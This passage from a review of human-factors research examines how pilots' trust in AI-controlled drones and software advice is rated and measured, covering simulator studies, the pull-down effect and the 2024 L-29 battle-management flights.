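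The Canadian airplane could also fly with its pilot at a ground station, so it would suit a direct test in which the same pilots supervised the same maneuvers from the cockpit and from the ground. This would hold the pilot and the software constant, but it would not separate the effects of danger and motion, since both would change together. Wang and colleagues were reanalyzing flights made for other purposes, and they sorted their results by phase of flight, not by where the pilot sat.

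### Rating trust while directing drones

Studies of people who direct several uncrewed aircraft come closer to the job ACE envisioned for pilots. In *Effects of Trust Calibration on Human-Machine Team Performance in Operational Environments* (Hartzler, Scielzo and colleagues, 2023), 28 people, 11 of them with military service, searched for tornado survivors with four or eight simulated drones. Software suggested flight paths, some of which were useless or led through smoke. Participants could press a key at any time to raise or lower a trust rating from 1 to 5, and a prompt regularly reminded them to update it.

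Trusting behavior was associated with high ratings, but this is based on few choices, because participants read 81 percent of the 841 sets of suggestions before deciding and accepted only 23 sets unread. Participants also often ignored the prompt until a researcher told them to respond, which would be a more serious problem in a jet than in a simulator. Gibbs, Tanner and colleagues later combined these ratings with participants' gaze in a preliminary model that classified trust, described in *Towards a Real-Time Model of Trust in Human-Machine Team Paradigms* (2024).

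Scielzo and Lin then used the rating in their F-16 simulator. Of the 28 participants, 14 were military pilots who averaged about 1,600 flight hours, and 14 had little or no flying experience. Each participant flew four missions of up to 15 minutes, directing four uncrewed aircraft and deciding which of five contacts were real targets. The average rating was 3.82 in the two missions where the software's advice was mostly good and 2.37 in the two where it was mostly bad. The ratings also correlated at 0.59 with a longer questionnaire after each mission. This is good evidence that people can report changes in trust while they work in a fighter cockpit, although nobody in the simulator was in danger.

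Early advice seemed to matter most. In one mission the first three recommendations were good and the last two bad, and in another the first three were bad and the last two good. Trust in the first mission differed significantly from trust in the second, but not from trust in a mission where all five were good. If participants had simply averaged the advice, trust in the first mission (three good out of five) should have been closer to trust in the second (two out of five) than to trust in the all-good mission. The paper's list of mission designs gives a different sequence for two of the missions, so the finding needs to be replicated. However, Hartzler's team found a similar effect, with people rejecting more good suggestions in missions that had begun with poor ones. In ACE, the order in which pilots meet strong and weak agents could therefore affect the results, and nine pilots are too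 few to balance many orders.

The pilots reported more trust in technology in general than the non-pilots did, scoring 3.96 out of 5 on a questionnaire against 3.58. One would expect the opposite if flying made people wary. The pilots were also much older, averaging 50 years against 33, so cockpit experience may not explain the difference. We can learn little from either group about a 28-year-old pilot in a squadron.

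The simulator study was less successful at measuring body signals. Participants wore a wireless wrist sensor meant to record skin conductance and pulse, but the simulator's metal shell interfered with the connection and the experimenters made mistakes. Only the pilots' heart data were usable. Messages told pilots whether they had identified a contact correctly, and Scielzo and Lin compared heart rates within 30 seconds of those messages with heart rates during the rest of the mission. The difference was statistically significant but tiny, at 0.02 on a logarithmic scale where individual readings had a standard deviation of almost 0.3. A difference that small is practically useless for judging whether a particular pilot trusts the software at a particular moment. The wired equipment that the Iowa laboratory uses should at least avoid the lost connections.

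### Does one bad drone spoil trust in the rest?

Laboratory studies have found a "pull-down effect", in which one unreliable machine lowers people's trust in the reliable ones beside it. *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics* (Dolan, 2024) describes an Air Force experiment that looked for this effect in fighter pilots. Joseph Lyons and colleagues put 13 experienced pilots, some active and some retired, in a cockpit simulator. In each of six scenarios, the pilot watched four drones for errors and chose one to strike a ground target. Four of the scenarios included an unreliable drone.

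The unreliable drone didn't significantly lower the pilots' trust in the others. This is encouraging, because a pilot who stopped trusting all four drones after one mistake would waste three good aircraft. But a study of 13 pilots could easily miss a moderate effect. A comparison within each pilot has an 80 percent chance of detecting an average drop in trust only if that drop is at least about 0.85 times the standard deviation of the individual drops. Lyons himself told Dolan that the study needs replication.

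Pilots reported more workload with the unreliable drone, and less when they trusted a drone more. ACE's researchers assumed the same relationship between trust and workload. But the unreliable drone's errors could have separately increased workload, by giving pilots more to deal with, and reduced trust.

### The 2024 flights over Iowa

The Iowa laboratory's jets have already flown in this kind of arrangement. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Demonstrates Airborne Battle Management of AI-Controlled Aircraft* (2024) describes flights in which a battle manager in an L-39 directed two AI-controlled L-29s against two simulated enemy jets.

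Aerospace Testing International gives the fullest account of these flights. The team first flew one L-29 against a virtual opponent, then two L-29s that cooperated without a battle manager. In the final test, the battle manager sat in the back of the L-39 and assigned targets on a touchscreen, with commands such as "Hawk One engage adversary number two." The AI chose the maneuvers, switched the radar on and off and fired virtual missiles. It sent its commands to the autopilot. A year earlier, according to Lockheed Martin, the laboratory's pilots had flown the L-29s themselves, following the AI's cues for heading, altitude and speed.

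None of the published accounts from Lockheed Martin, the Operator Performance Laboratory (2024) and Aerospace Testing International mentions measuring the battle manager's trust. The laboratory has the equipment and may have recorded something, but the accounts describe a demonstration of the AI and the touchscreen. Gabe Beard, who manages the work at Lockheed Martin, said "we are currently crawling" in how people send commands to the AI.

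The battle manager also had an easier job than many squadron pilots would. The War Zone's *Skunk Works Tests See AI-Enabled L-29 Jets Fly Mock Air-To-Air Mission* quotes Michael Atwood of the drone maker General Atomics, who found it "really hard to fly the airplane" while using a tablet to control drones. A pilot too busy flying to check on a drone would look just like one who trusts it.

ACE's signals would have to change to measure trust in this setting. The battle manager can't switch off a drone with a paddle switch, so researchers would have to count withdrawn or changed orders instead, leaving out those that only responded to a new threat. Heart signals might become more useful, because the battle manager doesn't feel the g-forces of the drone's hard turns. The cross-check ratio would have to cover the display that shows the drones, since they may be too far away to see.

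Researchers should also calculate the ratio separately for each aircraft, especially if pilots can distinguish good drones from bad ones as well as Lyons's pilots did. For example, a battle manager might spend 6 seconds of a minute checking Hawk One, 18 seconds checking Hawk Two and 36 seconds on everything else. The combined ratio is 24 ÷ 36, or 0.67, which suggests moderate doubt about both. The separate ratios, 0.17 and 0.5, suggest that Hawk Two has a problem, or perhaps is only in a harder fight.
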